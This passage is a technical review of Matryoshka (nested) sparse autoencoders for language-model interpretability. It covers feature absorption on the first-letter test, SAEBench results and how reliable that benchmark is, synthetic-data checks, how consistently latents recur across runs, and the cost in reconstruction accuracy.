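A latent's position in the dictionary determines how many of the prefixes' reconstruction errors it affects, so an important latent that starts near the end is badly placed. Nabeshima therefore re-sorted the dictionary at every batch so that important latents would consistently appear in the short prefixes. Latents with larger squared activations, weighted by the length of their decoder directions, moved towards the front. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda kept the order fixed and relied on gradient descent, which can move a feature to a suitable block by changing what the latents represent.

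Nabeshima later rechecked the evidence for re-sorting and lost confidence in it. Training without re-sorting seemed to give slightly better reconstruction at the same L0 and solve the synthetic problem about as often, and the code was simpler. Nabeshima also vaguely recalled that re-sorting made the early latents match those of small ordinary SAEs less closely and the middle latents match them more closely. These informal impressions from a few runs don't settle the matter. The joint paper's account of its synthetic experiment does not mention re-sorting.

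Sorting may not help much, because it ranks latents by how much they contribute to the reconstruction, and the nested loss already pushes the largest contributors forward. It would also move a strong, specific child latent like the one above to the front, and that order favors absorption.

### Nesting with other activation rules

The nested loss can be used with activation functions other than BatchTopK. *Mind the Tail* (2026) applies it to three kinds of SAE trained on DINOv3-B, an image model, each with ten prefixes. One uses TopK and another uses BatchTopK, both with 32 active latents. The third uses ReLU, which only sets negative values to zero, so it also needs an L1 penalty.

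Google DeepMind used nesting on a larger scale. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes an open collection of SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with up to about a million latents. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the training used a version of the Matryoshka loss to reduce absorption. These SAEs use JumpReLU, which keeps an activation only if it exceeds a threshold learned separately for each latent. A penalty on the squared distance between L0 and a target replaces the fixed budget. The added penalty for one more active latent then depends on how far L0 is above the target, so the calculation of that added penalty applies more directly to these SAEs than to BatchTopK ones.

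McDougall and colleagues also used this ordering to build an autoencoder that covers several layers at once. They started from prefixes of the single-layer SAEs instead of training from scratch. Simply joining the prefixes produced redundant latents, because early latents in different layers often represented nearly the same concept. They therefore went through the layers in order and, for each latent they picked, excluded its closest match in every later layer.

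Their training also penalizes latents that fire very often, and an aggressive version of this penalty removed every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens. This works against nesting for the most general concepts, because a short prefix gains most from latents that are active on many inputs. The parent in the worked example is present 40% of the time, so under the aggressive penalty it could not keep a single latent that fires wherever it occurs.

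## Does nesting reduce absorption and splitting?

The worked example predicts that a parent latent stays intact if some prefix contains it without its child. Bussmann and colleagues first checked this on artificial data whose true features they knew. They built a tree of 20 features, each with its own direction in a 20-dimensional space. A feature can appear only if its parent does, and each branch has a fixed probability. Each input is the sum of the directions of the features present, and on average 1.23 features are present.

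They trained an ordinary SAE and a nested one on these inputs, each with 20 latents, for 40,000 steps. In the ordinary SAE, parent latents did not fire when one of their children was present, and parents and children had very similar decoder directions. In the nested SAE, parents fired whether or not a child was present, and each latent's direction matched one true feature, apart from small errors that have a separate cause.

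In Nabeshima's earlier version of the experiment, most runs recovered the tree, but some left a few latents, usually just one, stuck in a bad state. One of two runs that computed the loss on every possible prefix at every step still missed a feature.

The experiment also makes the task easier than it would be in a language model. The dictionary has exactly as many latents as there are features, and the training controller is set to reach the true L0. Nobody knows either number for a real model. The features form a clean tree. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) cites another toy dataset, in which features on the same level are also correlated. A Matryoshka SAE could not fully reconstruct that data, while an SAE that picks its latents one at a time recovered the hierarchy.

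The toy tree used an L1 penalty, but Chanin and colleagues had already found that an ordinary BatchTopK SAE also shows absorption. Ten of the twelve features in their test occurred independently, each with probability 0.15. The parent occurred with probability 0.4, and the child occurred in 60% of the parent's cases. A faithful dictionary needs an average L0 of 1.5 + 0.4 + 0.24 = 2.14, and an absorbing one needs 1.9. The L0 budget was 2, which was enough for the absorbing dictionary but not for the faithful one.

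### Following one latent through TinyStories

There is no list of true features for a language model, so Nabeshima used small SAEs as the reference. Nabeshima trained ordinary SAEs with 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 latents at several places in the TinyStories model, then looked for each latent in much larger dictionaries.

The latent for female words is intact at 300 latents but not at 1,000. In an ordinary SAE with 25,000 latents, its closest match fires only on variants of "she". A Matryoshka SAE with the same width and the same L0 of 30 has a latent whose activations correlate at 0.98 with the original's. This SAE also has a latent for female names in general, without holes, and separate latents for Lily and Sue, so it represents three levels of the same hierarchy.

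To go beyond one example, Nabeshima matched each latent in a small SAE with its most correlated latent in the large SAE, then averaged these correlations. For the smaller reference SAEs, nested dictionaries had higher average correlations than ordinary ones of the same L0 at most places in the model. The exceptions were the activations before the first layer and the output of the first attention layer. Nabeshima still found what looked like absorption in the nested SAEs, but less often.

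This is weaker evidence than the toy tree. A high average shows that the large dictionary contains latents like those of a small SAE, but a small SAE can be wrong, because it tends to mix correlated features into one latent. The short prefixes of a Matryoshka SAE are in effect small SAEs trained on the same activations, so some resemblance should appear even where the small SAEs are wrong. The female-words latent is more convincing because a reader can check it against English. Lily is a female name, so a latent for female words should fire on it.

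### The first-letter test

Chanin and colleagues chose spelling because they wanted a hierarchy with indisputable answers. Every word has one first letter, so the feature for the word "short" always occurs with the feature for "starts with S". Gemma 2 2B also names first letters reliably, so the information must be somewhere in the model.

They gave the model prompts with a few solved examples, such as that "tartan" has the first letter T, followed by a new word. They recorded the activation vector at the new word and, for each letter, trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that finds the direction that best separates words starting with that letter from the rest. They trained the probes on 80% of the words and did all scoring on the other 20%. Each probe's direction serves as a proxy for the true direction of a feature such as "starts with S".

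An ideal SAE would have one latent per letter that fires on every word the probe recognises. Most letters had one or two latents that clearly lined up with the probe, but no SAE classified first letters as well as the probes did. One SAE on layer 3, with about 16,000 latents, had a latent for "starts with S" with an F1 score of 0.81. F1 combines the share of a latent's firings that are correct with the share of the right words it catches. This latent did not fire on "short", but a latent for "short" did. The "short" latent was only about a fifth as aligned with the S direction as the main latent, but its activation was about five times as large, so it supplied about as much of the S direction.

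Chanin and colleagues checked that this affected the model's behavior by ablation, setting a latent to zero and measuring the change in the model's answer. Removing the "short" latent damaged the spelling of "short" far more than removing any other latent did. Once they had taken the S direction out of the "short" latent, removing the latent no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore getting the first letter from the "short" latent's contribution.

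To score splitting, they trained a classifier on the single best latent for a letter, then on the best two, and so on. An additional latent counted as part of a split if it raised F1 by more than 0.03. For the split between capital L and small l, the second latent raised F1 by about 0.08. Where a letter had not split, extra latents typically added less than 0.01.

The absorption rate takes more steps:

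1. Find the main latents for the letter, including any that came from splitting.
2. Collect the test words on which all of them are silent, although the probe gets the letter right.
3. Ablate the other active latents on each of these words and find the one with the largest effect on the spelling.
4. Count the word as absorbed if that latent has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe direction and its effect exceeds the runner-up's by at least 1.0.
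5. Divide the number of absorbed words by the number of words the probe classified correctly.

The strict conditions make this an underestimate, because it misses cases in which several latents absorb the feature together or the main latent still fires weakly. The method also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will answer, so ablating anything at the original word has little effect. Even so, Chanin and colleagues found absorption in SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B, with both L1 and TopK training. The rate varied widely from letter to letter, with no obvious pattern across layers.

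Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a collection of eight tests for SAEs, replaced the ablation with a calculation that works at every layer. For each word, they add up how much the main latents contribute along the probe direction, and how much other latents contribute:

absorption = other / (other + main)

If the S latent contributes 1 and the "short" latent contributes 3, the word scores 0.75. A word scores zero if the main latents account for all of the letter direction. The final score is the average over all words that the probe classifies correctly. This version detects partial absorption and absorption by several latents at once.

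The benchmark's version is also less strict. By default, it counts any latent with a positive component along the probe direction as absorbing, however small the component. Many unrelated latents that each overlap slightly with the S direction could therefore raise the score even if no latent clearly fails to fire where it should. Scores from the two versions are not interchangeable.

### What nesting did on Gemma 2 2B

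Bussmann and colleagues ran SAEBench's tests on SAEs with 65,536 latents, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. At an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE and 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE. The ordinary SAE needed three latents per first letter on average, and the Matryoshka SAE needed one.

The absorption and splitting scores have to be read together, because every latent the splitting test finds is added to the main latents, and only cases the main latents miss can count as absorbed. An SAE could therefore get a low absorption rate by splitting each letter cleanly into several latents. The Matryoshka SAE scored better than the ordinary SAE on both measures, so it did not reduce one problem by worsening the other.

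Absorption changed when Bussmann and colleagues varied the amount of nesting in SAEs of the same width trained on 200 million tokens. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of two SAEs, where some other difference in training could have caused the gap.

| Number of prefixes | Latents in the first prefix | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary BatchTopK) | 65,536 | worst |
| 3 | 8,192 | worse than with five prefixes |
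| 5 | 2,048 | the standard design |
| 10 | 384 | slightly better than with five prefixes |

Weighting each prefix's error by the number of latents it adds, which gives the full dictionary more weight, also increased absorption compared with equal weights. Stopping the gradients between blocks reduced it at low L0. All of these results are in the direction the theory predicts. But the variants with the least absorption did worse on some other tests, so more nesting is not better in every respect.

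### Results from other experiments

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs* had already reported much lower absorption and splitting in a 36,864-latent dictionary. Karvonen and colleagues then tested more than 200 SAEs of seven designs at widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. The Matryoshka SAEs had the best absorption scores. As width grew, absorption got worse in every other design but only slightly worse in the Matryoshka SAEs. This trend matters more than the score at any one width, because the original complaint about ordinary SAEs was that they get worse as they grow.

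These results are not an independent replication, because Karvonen and Nanda worked on both projects, and Bussmann and colleagues took their ordinary SAEs and tests from SAEBench. The advantage also varied with the language model, and absorption scores on the much smaller Pythia-160M showed a substantially different pattern. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that small models represent concepts such as spelling less clearly, in which case the test would have little to measure.

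Cao and colleagues ran a more independent check on layer 5 of GPT-2 Small. They trained SAEs with 24,576 latents at four values of L0 from 32 to 80, using TopK instead of BatchTopK. Matryoshka SAEs with two or four prefixes did better than an ordinary TopK SAE on absorption and splitting at every L0. GPT-2 Small is about the same size as Pythia-160M, so model size alone probably does not explain the Pythia result. Cao and colleagues' own design, which assigns each child latent to a parent, matched the Matryoshka SAEs at this width and beat them at about 6,000 latents.

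The size of the benefit is less certain than its direction. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives SAEBench absorption scores for a Matryoshka SAE from another group. The mean absorbed fraction was 0.22, the rate of full absorption was 0.25, and each letter took about two latents. These results are far from 0.05 and one latent, which suggests that 0.05 is not a typical score for every Matryoshka SAE. The paper compares this SAE only with a new design that also encourages latents to stay active over neighbouring words, so it gives no estimate of how much nesting helped.

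It is also unclear how much the score varies by chance. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured the noise in most of SAEBench's tests but left out absorption, reasoning that it diagnoses one specific failure rather than measuring general quality. A tenfold gap is unlikely to be noise, but small differences between Matryoshka variants, such as the one between five and ten prefixes, could be.

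### Why spelling is an easy case

The evidence from real models rests mostly on first letters, and first letters suit the method unusually well. In the worked example, a child more than about 1.7 times as strong as its parent took the parent's place in the short prefix. More generally, let the child be s times as strong as the parent, and let the parent occur with it with probability r and without it with probability q. A latent for the parent removes an expected squared error of q + r, and a latent for the two together removes r(1 + s²). The parent gets the place only if

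q > s²r

In other words, the parent must occur without this particular child more than s² times as often as with it. The "short" latent fired about five times as strongly as the S latent, so other words that start with S must be more than 25 times as common as "short", which they easily are. Each letter has thousands of children, almost all of them rare, so the condition holds for nearly every one.

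Other hierarchies are less lopsided than spelling. If a general feature for days of the week has seven equally common children, it occurs without any given child six times as often as with it, and it loses its place in the first prefix once a child is more than about 2.4 times as strong. This simplified calculation assumes that features are at right angles and that the first prefix has one place, whereas a real one has 2,048, but it shows why a good score on spelling may not carry over to other hierarchies.

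A commenter on Nabeshima's work raised an extreme version of the problem. Suppose the parent occurs with probability 0.3 and strength 2, and the child occurs in half of those cases with strength 10. The next table compares three two-latent dictionaries, each of which reconstructs every input perfectly when both latents are available.

| Dictionary | Expected error of the first latent alone | L0 |
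|---|---|---|
| Faithful, parent first | 15 | 0.45 |
| Faithful, child first | 1.2 | 0.45 |
| Absorbing, child first | 0.6 | 0.30 |

Without a sparsity penalty, an ordinary loss would be the same for all three dictionaries, but the nested loss would still be lowest for the absorbing one, so here the nesting itself favors absorption. The commenter thought that such cases might never arise in real language models. The "short" latent's large activation suggests that strong children do exist, and that the letters avoid the problem because their children are so rare.

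### Rare parents and shared blocks

Nesting does not protect a parent latent from absorption by a child in the same block. First-letter latents are less likely than most to share a block with their children. Almost every word has a first letter, so training should push these latents into the first prefixes and the latents for single words into later ones.

A rarer hierarchy may never be separated in this way. The last block holds more than half of the standard Gemma dictionary. If latents for dogs and Labradors both end up there, they are trained the same way as in an ordinary SAE. The first-letter test would not detect this, because its parent features are among the most common in the language and it never examines most of the latents in the large dictionary.

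Random prefixes offer limited help to adjacent latents. Nabeshima expected this kind of problem when the child occurs about as often as the parent does without it. Latents trained with 100 prefixes per step looked similar, at a quick glance, to those trained with ten.

Absorption tests are beginning to cover concepts other than spelling. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured absorption in GPT-2 for families of related concepts as well as for spelling. SAEs that give each feature a small group of latents had less absorption than ordinary SAEs, though their reconstruction was somewhat worse. The main comparison does not include Matryoshka SAEs, but the same concept families could be used to test whether the benefit of nesting extends beyond spelling.

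Dalili and Mahdavi's work also points to splitting that does not come from a hierarchy. In Mistral-7B, the twelve months lie on a ring, and moving an activation around the ring changes which month the model predicts. They selected 77 latents of an ordinary SAE for their response to month names, compared with eight groups in their own design. They prove that if a feature fills a plane and only one latent may fire for it, halving the permitted error at least doubles the lower bound on the number of latents needed. Two latents that fire together could cover the plane exactly if their activations could be negative. A short prefix has few latents and might favour such a compact solution, but the later blocks can still add one latent for each month.

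## Do nested dictionaries do better on other tests, and can the tests be trusted?

The first-letter test covers one kind of hierarchy, and a dictionary could pass it but be of little use for anything else. SAEBench therefore also contains tests of general quality. They check whether the latents help with tasks that a good dictionary should make easy. None of them compares the latents with the language model's true features, because nobody knows what those are.

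### What the tests measure

Sparse probing measures how well a few latents predict a property of a text. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text is in French, the test picks the k latents that best separate the two answers, trains a simple classifier on them and measures its accuracy. High accuracy at k = 1 means a single latent comes close to capturing the concept.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on biased data, for example biographies in which all the nurses are women and all the doctors are men. The classifier may rely on gender instead of profession. The test sets the N latents most associated with gender to zero and reports what fraction of the accuracy gap between the biased classifier and an unbiased one this closes. If the biased classifier gets 60% right on balanced data, the unbiased one gets 90% and the edited one gets 75%, the score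 is 0.5.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses a separate classifier for each of several professions. The test removes the N latents that matter most to one classifier, and the score is the drop in that classifier's accuracy minus the average drop for the others. A high score means that the dictionary represents the professions with largely separate latents.

Automated interpretability tests whether a language model's description of a latent predicts where the latent fires. It is a version of the test Peter and Søgaard used, and SAEBench usually runs it on 1,000 latents.

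### The scores in 2025

Bussmann and colleagues ran these tests on Gemma 2 2B with dictionaries of 65,536 latents at five L0 values from 20 to 320. They compared Matryoshka SAEs with six other designs trained on the same data in the same order. The Matryoshka SAEs clearly led on both concept-removal tests, SCR and TPP. On 35 sparse-probing tasks about professions, sentiment, language, code and news, they scored best at low L0 and beat ordinary BatchTopK SAEs at every L0. On automated interpretability, they scored about the same as BatchTopK and higher than many other designs.

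Bussmann and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents and averaged the scores over three values of L0. Almost every Matryoshka score improved or held steady as the dictionary grew, while the other designs' scores often got worse.

The advantage disappeared on small models trained only on chess or Othello games. For these models, researchers can list many of the relevant features in advance, such as which piece stands on which square, then check how well the latents match them and how much of the board a reader could reconstruct from the latents. Matryoshka SAEs did about as well as other designs when L0 was below 150 and slightly worse above it. Bussmann and colleagues suggest that an L0 of 150 is large for the chess model, whose activation vectors have only 512 entries. That could explain the slightly worse results above 150, but not why Matryoshka SAEs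 had no lead below it. Perhaps many board features are not general or specific versions of each other, in which case nesting would help little.

SCR also influenced Bussmann and colleagues' choice of design. Variants that used three prefixes, put less weight on the short prefixes, or stopped gradients between blocks all scored worse on SCR than the standard version. They favored fixed prefixes over random ones partly because fixed prefixes scored slightly better on SCR and sparse probing.

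### How much the scores vary by chance

In May 2026, Chanin audited six SAEBench tests: the four above, a version of sparse probing called sae-probes that uses 113 tasks, and RAVEL. RAVEL checks whether removing latents can change a model's answer about one attribute of a city, such as its country, without affecting its answers about the others. The audit did not cover the absorption score, on which nested dictionaries had their most striking result.

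To measure the noise in the tests, Chanin ran each one five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. The SAE has about 65,000 latents and comes from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's open collection for the Gemma 2 models. Since the SAE never changed, any difference between the five scores was noise. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores on a test, two SAEs scored once each have to differ by about 3.9s before the gap is reliable at the usual 95% level.

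For sae-probes with five latents, the score was 0.800 and the smallest reliable gap was 0.008. For TPP with ten latents removed, the usual setting, the score was 0.025 and the smallest reliable gap works out to about 0.04, larger than the score.

Training adds more chance variation, because two SAEs with the same settings but different starting weights can get different scores. Chanin trained four variants of Matryoshka SAE, each from three seeds. The variants used one, two, three or four prefixes of random length at each training step, plus the full dictionary. Only seven of 34 scores differed between variants by clearly more than chance would explain. Four of the seven measured reconstruction or the share of latents still in use, two came from sae-probes and one from RAVEL. For the default sparse-probing test with one latent, the variant accounted for 5% of the variation in scores and the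 training seed for 71%. For nine scores, including SCR and TPP with ten latents removed, a different variant scored best with each seed. Random rankings would produce this result at least as often.

The four variants may not differ much in quality, so the tests may have had little to detect. All four drew their random prefixes from the same distribution and differed mainly in how much the full dictionary's error counted in the loss, where it is one of two terms with one random prefix and one of five with four. Reconstruction error reflected this difference and was lower with fewer random prefixes in every seed. The result still matters for the design choices above, because researchers mostly use these tests to choose between similar variants. So a slightly better SCR score for fixed prefixes is weak evidence that they are better.

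The tests are more reliable for comparing different designs. Chanin also trained two ordinary BatchTopK SAEs and two Matryoshka SAEs, with an L0 of 50 or 100, on 1.5 billion tokens each. Different tests' rankings of these four SAEs had an average rank correlation of 0.44, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. For the four Matryoshka variants, it was only 0.08.

### Scores that fall during training

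Across checkpoints from the longer runs, SCR and TPP scores with 500 latents removed fell as training went on for all four SAEs. Taken at face value, this would mean that training makes an SAE worse.

SCR also changed with training at the usual setting of ten latents. It fell by 0.065 per billion training tokens for the ordinary SAE with an L0 of 50 and by 0.033 for the one with an L0 of 100, but rose by 0.005 for the Matryoshka SAE with an L0 of 50. At an L0 of 50, the gap between the two designs therefore widened by about 0.07 per billion tokens, more than twice the smallest reliable gap of 0.031. A Matryoshka SAE's lead on SCR thus depends on how long both SAEs were trained.

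Chanin treats the falling scores as a fault in the tests. The scores could partly reflect a real decline, because the loss rewards absorption and longer training may produce more of it. A general latent that fails to fire on some examples of its concept would be worse for isolating a concept such as gender. This explanation fits the ordinary SAEs better than the Matryoshka SAEs, whose scores also fell when the tests removed 50 or more latents. To settle the question, researchers need data whose true features they know.

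### Synthetic data with known features

The standard data set in SynthSAEBench, by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, has 16,384 features in a 768-dimensional space. Of these, 10,880 form 128 trees, each with three levels below the root and four children for every parent. A child can occur only with its parent, and two children of the same parent never occur together. A few features are common and most are rare, and on average 34 are present in each input. The SAEs have 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features. An SAE trained on a language model presumably also has fewer latents than the model has features.

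Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used two measures of quality that are impossible on a real model. For direction match, they paired each latent with one true feature and averaged the pairs' cosine similarities. They also computed F1, the measure from the first-letter test, to check whether each latent fires when, and only when, its feature is present.

Matryoshka SAEs scored best on both measures, although their reconstruction was poor. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose their latents one at a time, reconstructed the data best but matched the true features badly. On this data, reconstruction is a poor guide to whether an SAE has found the right features. The result came from five training runs at each L0 and agrees with the 2025 scores on real models.

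The best F1 was only about 0.88, even though every feature in the data is a single direction, as SAEs assume. Simple classifiers trained on the activations, with the true labels for the 4,096 most common features, reached 0.974. Raising L0 made latents fire more often, both when they should and when they should not.

The data also suit nested dictionaries. A parent with four equally common children occurs without any given child at least three times as often as with it. By the condition q > s²r from the first-letter calculation, a child would have to be more than about 1.7 times as strong as its parent to displace it from a short prefix. Average strengths range from 4 to 5, and children are on average no stronger than their parents. The data therefore contain few children strong and common enough for the nested loss itself to favor absorption.

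Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also varied the data. Matryoshka SAEs still led when the trees were twice as deep, when features were more strongly correlated and when features occurred more or less often. When the strength of each feature varied widely between inputs, F1 fell for every design, and SAEs trained with the old L1 penalty had the best direction match, an exception nobody has explained. The data fit the assumptions SAEs are built on, so a design that fails on them is unlikely to work on a language model, but success on them doesn't guarantee that it will.

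### Do better dictionaries score higher?

Chanin used the same synthetic data to check the tests, scoring 35 trained SAEs, seven from each of five designs, on synthetic versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP. Chanin then compared each test's ranking of the SAEs with their ranking by direction match. The table shows these rank correlations alongside the noise measurements from the Gemma Scope SAE. A dash means the test had no synthetic version.

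| Test | Latents used or removed | Score on the Gemma Scope SAE | Smallest reliable gap | Rank correlation with direction match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes | 5 | 0.800 | 0.008 | – |
| Sparse probing | 1 | 0.722 | 0.035 | 0.48 to 0.70 |
| Automated interpretability | – | 0.839 | 0.016 | – |
| SCR | 10 | 0.174 | 0.031 | 0.65 |
| SCR | 500 | 0.351 | 0.086 | −0.64 |
| TPP | 10 | 0.025 | about 0.04 | −0.03 |
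| TPP | 500 | 0.345 | 0.039 | 0.60 |

Sparse probing is the most reliable of these tests. Its range in the table covers both single features and combinations such as "either of these two features is present". However, its scores can be too close to the maximum to distinguish good dictionaries. With 16 latents, almost every trained SAE had above 0.99 accuracy on single features, although the SAEs' direction match ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The test is therefore more useful for identifying bad dictionaries than for comparing good ones.

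SCR with ten latents removed failed a simpler check, although it looks acceptable in the table. Chanin built a perfect dictionary, with the decoder directions of the 4,096 most common features and exactly correct activations. It scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, possibly because the test always removes the same number of latents. A perfect dictionary may need only one or two latents for the unwanted concept, so removing ten would also destroy useful information. A dictionary that spreads the concept over ten latents would lose less.

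The result also depended on the data. Among trained SAEs, the rank correlation between SCR and direction match was 0.90 when feature strengths varied more and −0.10 when features occurred 1.5 times as often. Each correlation comes from only five SAEs, so both are imprecise, but a useful test's correlation with direction match should not change sign between two reasonable data sets.

TPP with ten latents did not correlate with direction match. For features outside the 4,096 that the SAEs had room for, its correlation rose to 0.42, the opposite of what a sound test should show. Chanin recommends dropping both SCR and TPP.

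This removes much of the support that the 2025 concept-removal scores gave to nesting, but it doesn't show that nesting failed to help. The evidence for nesting now comes mainly from the absorption scores, the lead in sparse probing at low L0, and the synthetic results. Sparse probing is a sounder test than concept removal, and the synthetic tests measure quality directly.

### Trained dictionaries against random ones

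A good score means little if an untrained dictionary would score as well. Chanin reports that in 2026, Korznikov and colleagues found that baselines built from random features matched trained SAEs on automated interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing, in which researchers use latents to change a model's behavior.

Chanin's own controls gave more mixed results. They used a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents and a shortened version of the tests. One control replaced the weights with random numbers but kept L0 the same. The other kept the trained encoder but shuffled the decoder directions, so each latent added the wrong direction to the reconstruction.

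| Test | Trained SAE | Random weights | Shuffled decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.858 | 0.744 | 0.857 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.881 | 0.745 | 0.881 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.694 | 0.790 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.291 | 0.290 |

The trained SAE beat the random one on every test, which seems to contradict Korznikov and colleagues. The outcome may depend on which parts of the SAE a baseline randomizes. Even in Chanin's table, an SAE with random weights gets about 74% accuracy in sparse probing, so a reader who expects a useless dictionary to score 50% will overrate a trained one.

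Shuffling the decoder revealed another weakness in the tests. Sparse probing and automated interpretability scores depend only on when latents fire, so they cannot reveal wrong decoder directions. This matters for absorption, which damages both the encoder and the decoder. Sparse probing can show that a parent latent fails to fire where it should, but not that the parent's direction has been mixed into the child latent's decoder direction. SCR and RAVEL scores do depend on the decoder, and they collapsed when it was shuffled. SCR can therefore be used to identify a broken dictionary, even though it ranks good ones badly.

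### Do the same latents come back?

If a latent reflects something in the language model, a second training run should find it again. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should measure this routinely. They use the same calculation as direction match, but pair the latents of two independently trained SAEs with each other instead of with true features. A score of 1 means the two dictionaries contain the same directions.

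They trained seven designs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M, three runs each, and tuned every design for the highest agreement between runs. TopK and BatchTopK scored highest, with TopK at about 0.80, so the Matryoshka version of BatchTopK agreed less between runs than the plain one. This result may not carry over to larger models, since SAEBench's absorption scores also followed an unusual pattern on Pythia-160M, which is a small model. On Gemma 2 2B, though, Wang and colleagues' fully ordered design, which nests more tightly than Matryoshka SAEs, also agreed less between runs than they did on most latents.

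Latents that fire more often tend to recur more consistently. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs, matched latents that fired on fewer than about 2.4 tokens per million had an average similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent group. The early latents of a Matryoshka SAE fire often, so they would probably recur more than later ones even if nesting had no effect.

Training runs can agree with each other and still be wrong. In the worked example, if an ordinary SAE reached the absorbing dictionary in every run, the runs would agree perfectly on the wrong answer. Runs can also disagree when each is close to correct. On synthetic data with twice as many latents as features, SAEs matched the true directions at 0.95 but each other at only 0.77, because several latents fitted each feature well and different runs favored different ones.

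*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* tries to make the early latents recur. It starts from a released Matryoshka SAE on Gemma 2 2B and retrains it seven times. After each run, it scores the latents of the shortest prefix by their effect on the language model's next-word predictions and keeps the smallest set that accounts for 90% of the total effect. The next run keeps those latents' encoder directions frozen and relearns everything else. The method selected 197 latents in both of the last two runs.

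Seven independent runs might not find the same 197 latents, since each run inherited the directions that the previous one had selected. But a control showed that the selected directions are useful. When the first latents had random frozen directions instead, training drove their activity towards zero, while the selected ones stayed active. Reuse depended heavily on L0. Few latents survived from run to run at a target L0 of 20 to 80, many did at 160 and 320, and training could collapse at 640. New SAEs built around the 197 directions did better than ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on several tests, especially absorption and RAVEL, but their automated-interpretability scores dropped sharply at the lowest L0.

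### Adoption

The largest known use of nesting is Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2. According to Chanin, it appears to draw its prefix lengths at random, with a length equally likely to fall in any doubling, such as 64 to 128 latents or 16,384 to 32,768. The reasoning is that each doubling changes what a prefix can represent by about the same amount. Bussmann and colleagues used fixed prefix lengths in the other best-known version of the method, and the existing tests can hardly show which choice is better.

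Researchers can also train their own Matryoshka SAEs with open-source code from Bussmann and colleagues. Researchers working on new SAE designs often use Matryoshka SAEs as a baseline or starting point, as in the distillation experiment.

One large laboratory's adoption of SAEs is not evidence that they are the best tool for a given job. Chanin cites work by Kantamneni and colleagues in which classifiers built on SAE latents did worse than plain ones trained on the activations, even when data were scarce or badly labeled. In 2025 several of the researchers behind Gemma Scope 2 reported similar results on a safety-related probing task and said their team would give SAE research a lower priority. On the synthetic data, even the best nested dictionaries do worse than plain classifiers.

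## How much reconstruction accuracy does nesting cost?

Nested dictionaries reconstruct activations slightly worse than ordinary ones. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40, Bussmann and colleagues found that a Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance in the activations and an ordinary BatchTopK SAE explained 72%. The Matryoshka SAE therefore left about 7% more variance unexplained (30% versus 28%).

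*Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports that Matryoshka SAEs explain one percentage point less variance than ordinary SAEs at L0 values of 32, 64 and 129. The figures are rounded to whole percentages, so the true gap could be anywhere from almost nothing to two points. Doubling L0 from 32 to 64 raised the variance explained by about one point for both designs, and so did doubling the dictionary's width at an L0 of 64. A Matryoshka SAE therefore needed roughly twice the width, or twice the L0 at the sparse end, to match an ordinary SAE.

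Nabeshima found similar results on the TinyStories model. At equal L0, a nested dictionary often reconstructed about as well as an ordinary one 0.4 times its size, so 25,000 nested latents were equivalent to about 10,000 ordinary ones.

Peter and Søgaard found a smaller drop in accuracy on layer 2 of Gemma 2 2B, where a Matryoshka SAE reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary TopK SAE of the same size at L0 values from 64 to 512. Their shortest prefix had 16,384 latents, eight times as many as Bussmann and colleagues' shortest, so it probably constrained the full dictionary less.

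Variance explained counts every direction in the activation vector equally, but the language model may depend on some directions more than others. Downstream loss, the model's prediction error when it runs on the reconstruction, reflects this dependence. Bussmann and colleagues found little difference in downstream loss between the designs, especially at higher L0. They suggest that Matryoshka latents capture more of what the language model uses. Alternatively, both reconstructions may be accurate enough at high L0 that a small difference in error has little effect on the predictions.

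### Prefixes used alone

A user can run a prefix as a smaller SAE, so the quality of each prefix matters too. Bussmann and colleagues compared each of the five prefixes of their 36,864-latent dictionary with a separate BatchTopK SAE of the same size and L0.

The separate SAEs explained more variance. The difference in downstream loss shrank as the prefixes grew. This makes sense because training has to adjust the earliest latents to work with the later ones, while a separate small SAE is trained only to reduce its own error.

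Peter and Søgaard, by contrast, found that the first 16,384 latents of their 65,536-latent Matryoshka SAE reconstructed better than a separate SAE with 16,384 latents. But the 16,384 most important latents of an ordinary 65,536-latent SAE also did better than the separate SAE, so nesting cannot be the whole explanation. The 16,384 most important latents of an ordinary 32,768-latent SAE did better still. They suspect that a larger dictionary splits its concepts over more latents, so cutting it to a small fraction of its size loses more. They used a different layer and activation rule from Bussmann and colleagues and a tenth of the training data, and it is unclear which result is more typical.

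### Training time

Bussmann and colleagues found that training with five prefixes took about 50% longer. Peter and Søgaard measured about 25% more time per step with three prefixes, and found that the overhead shrinks for sparser and larger SAEs.

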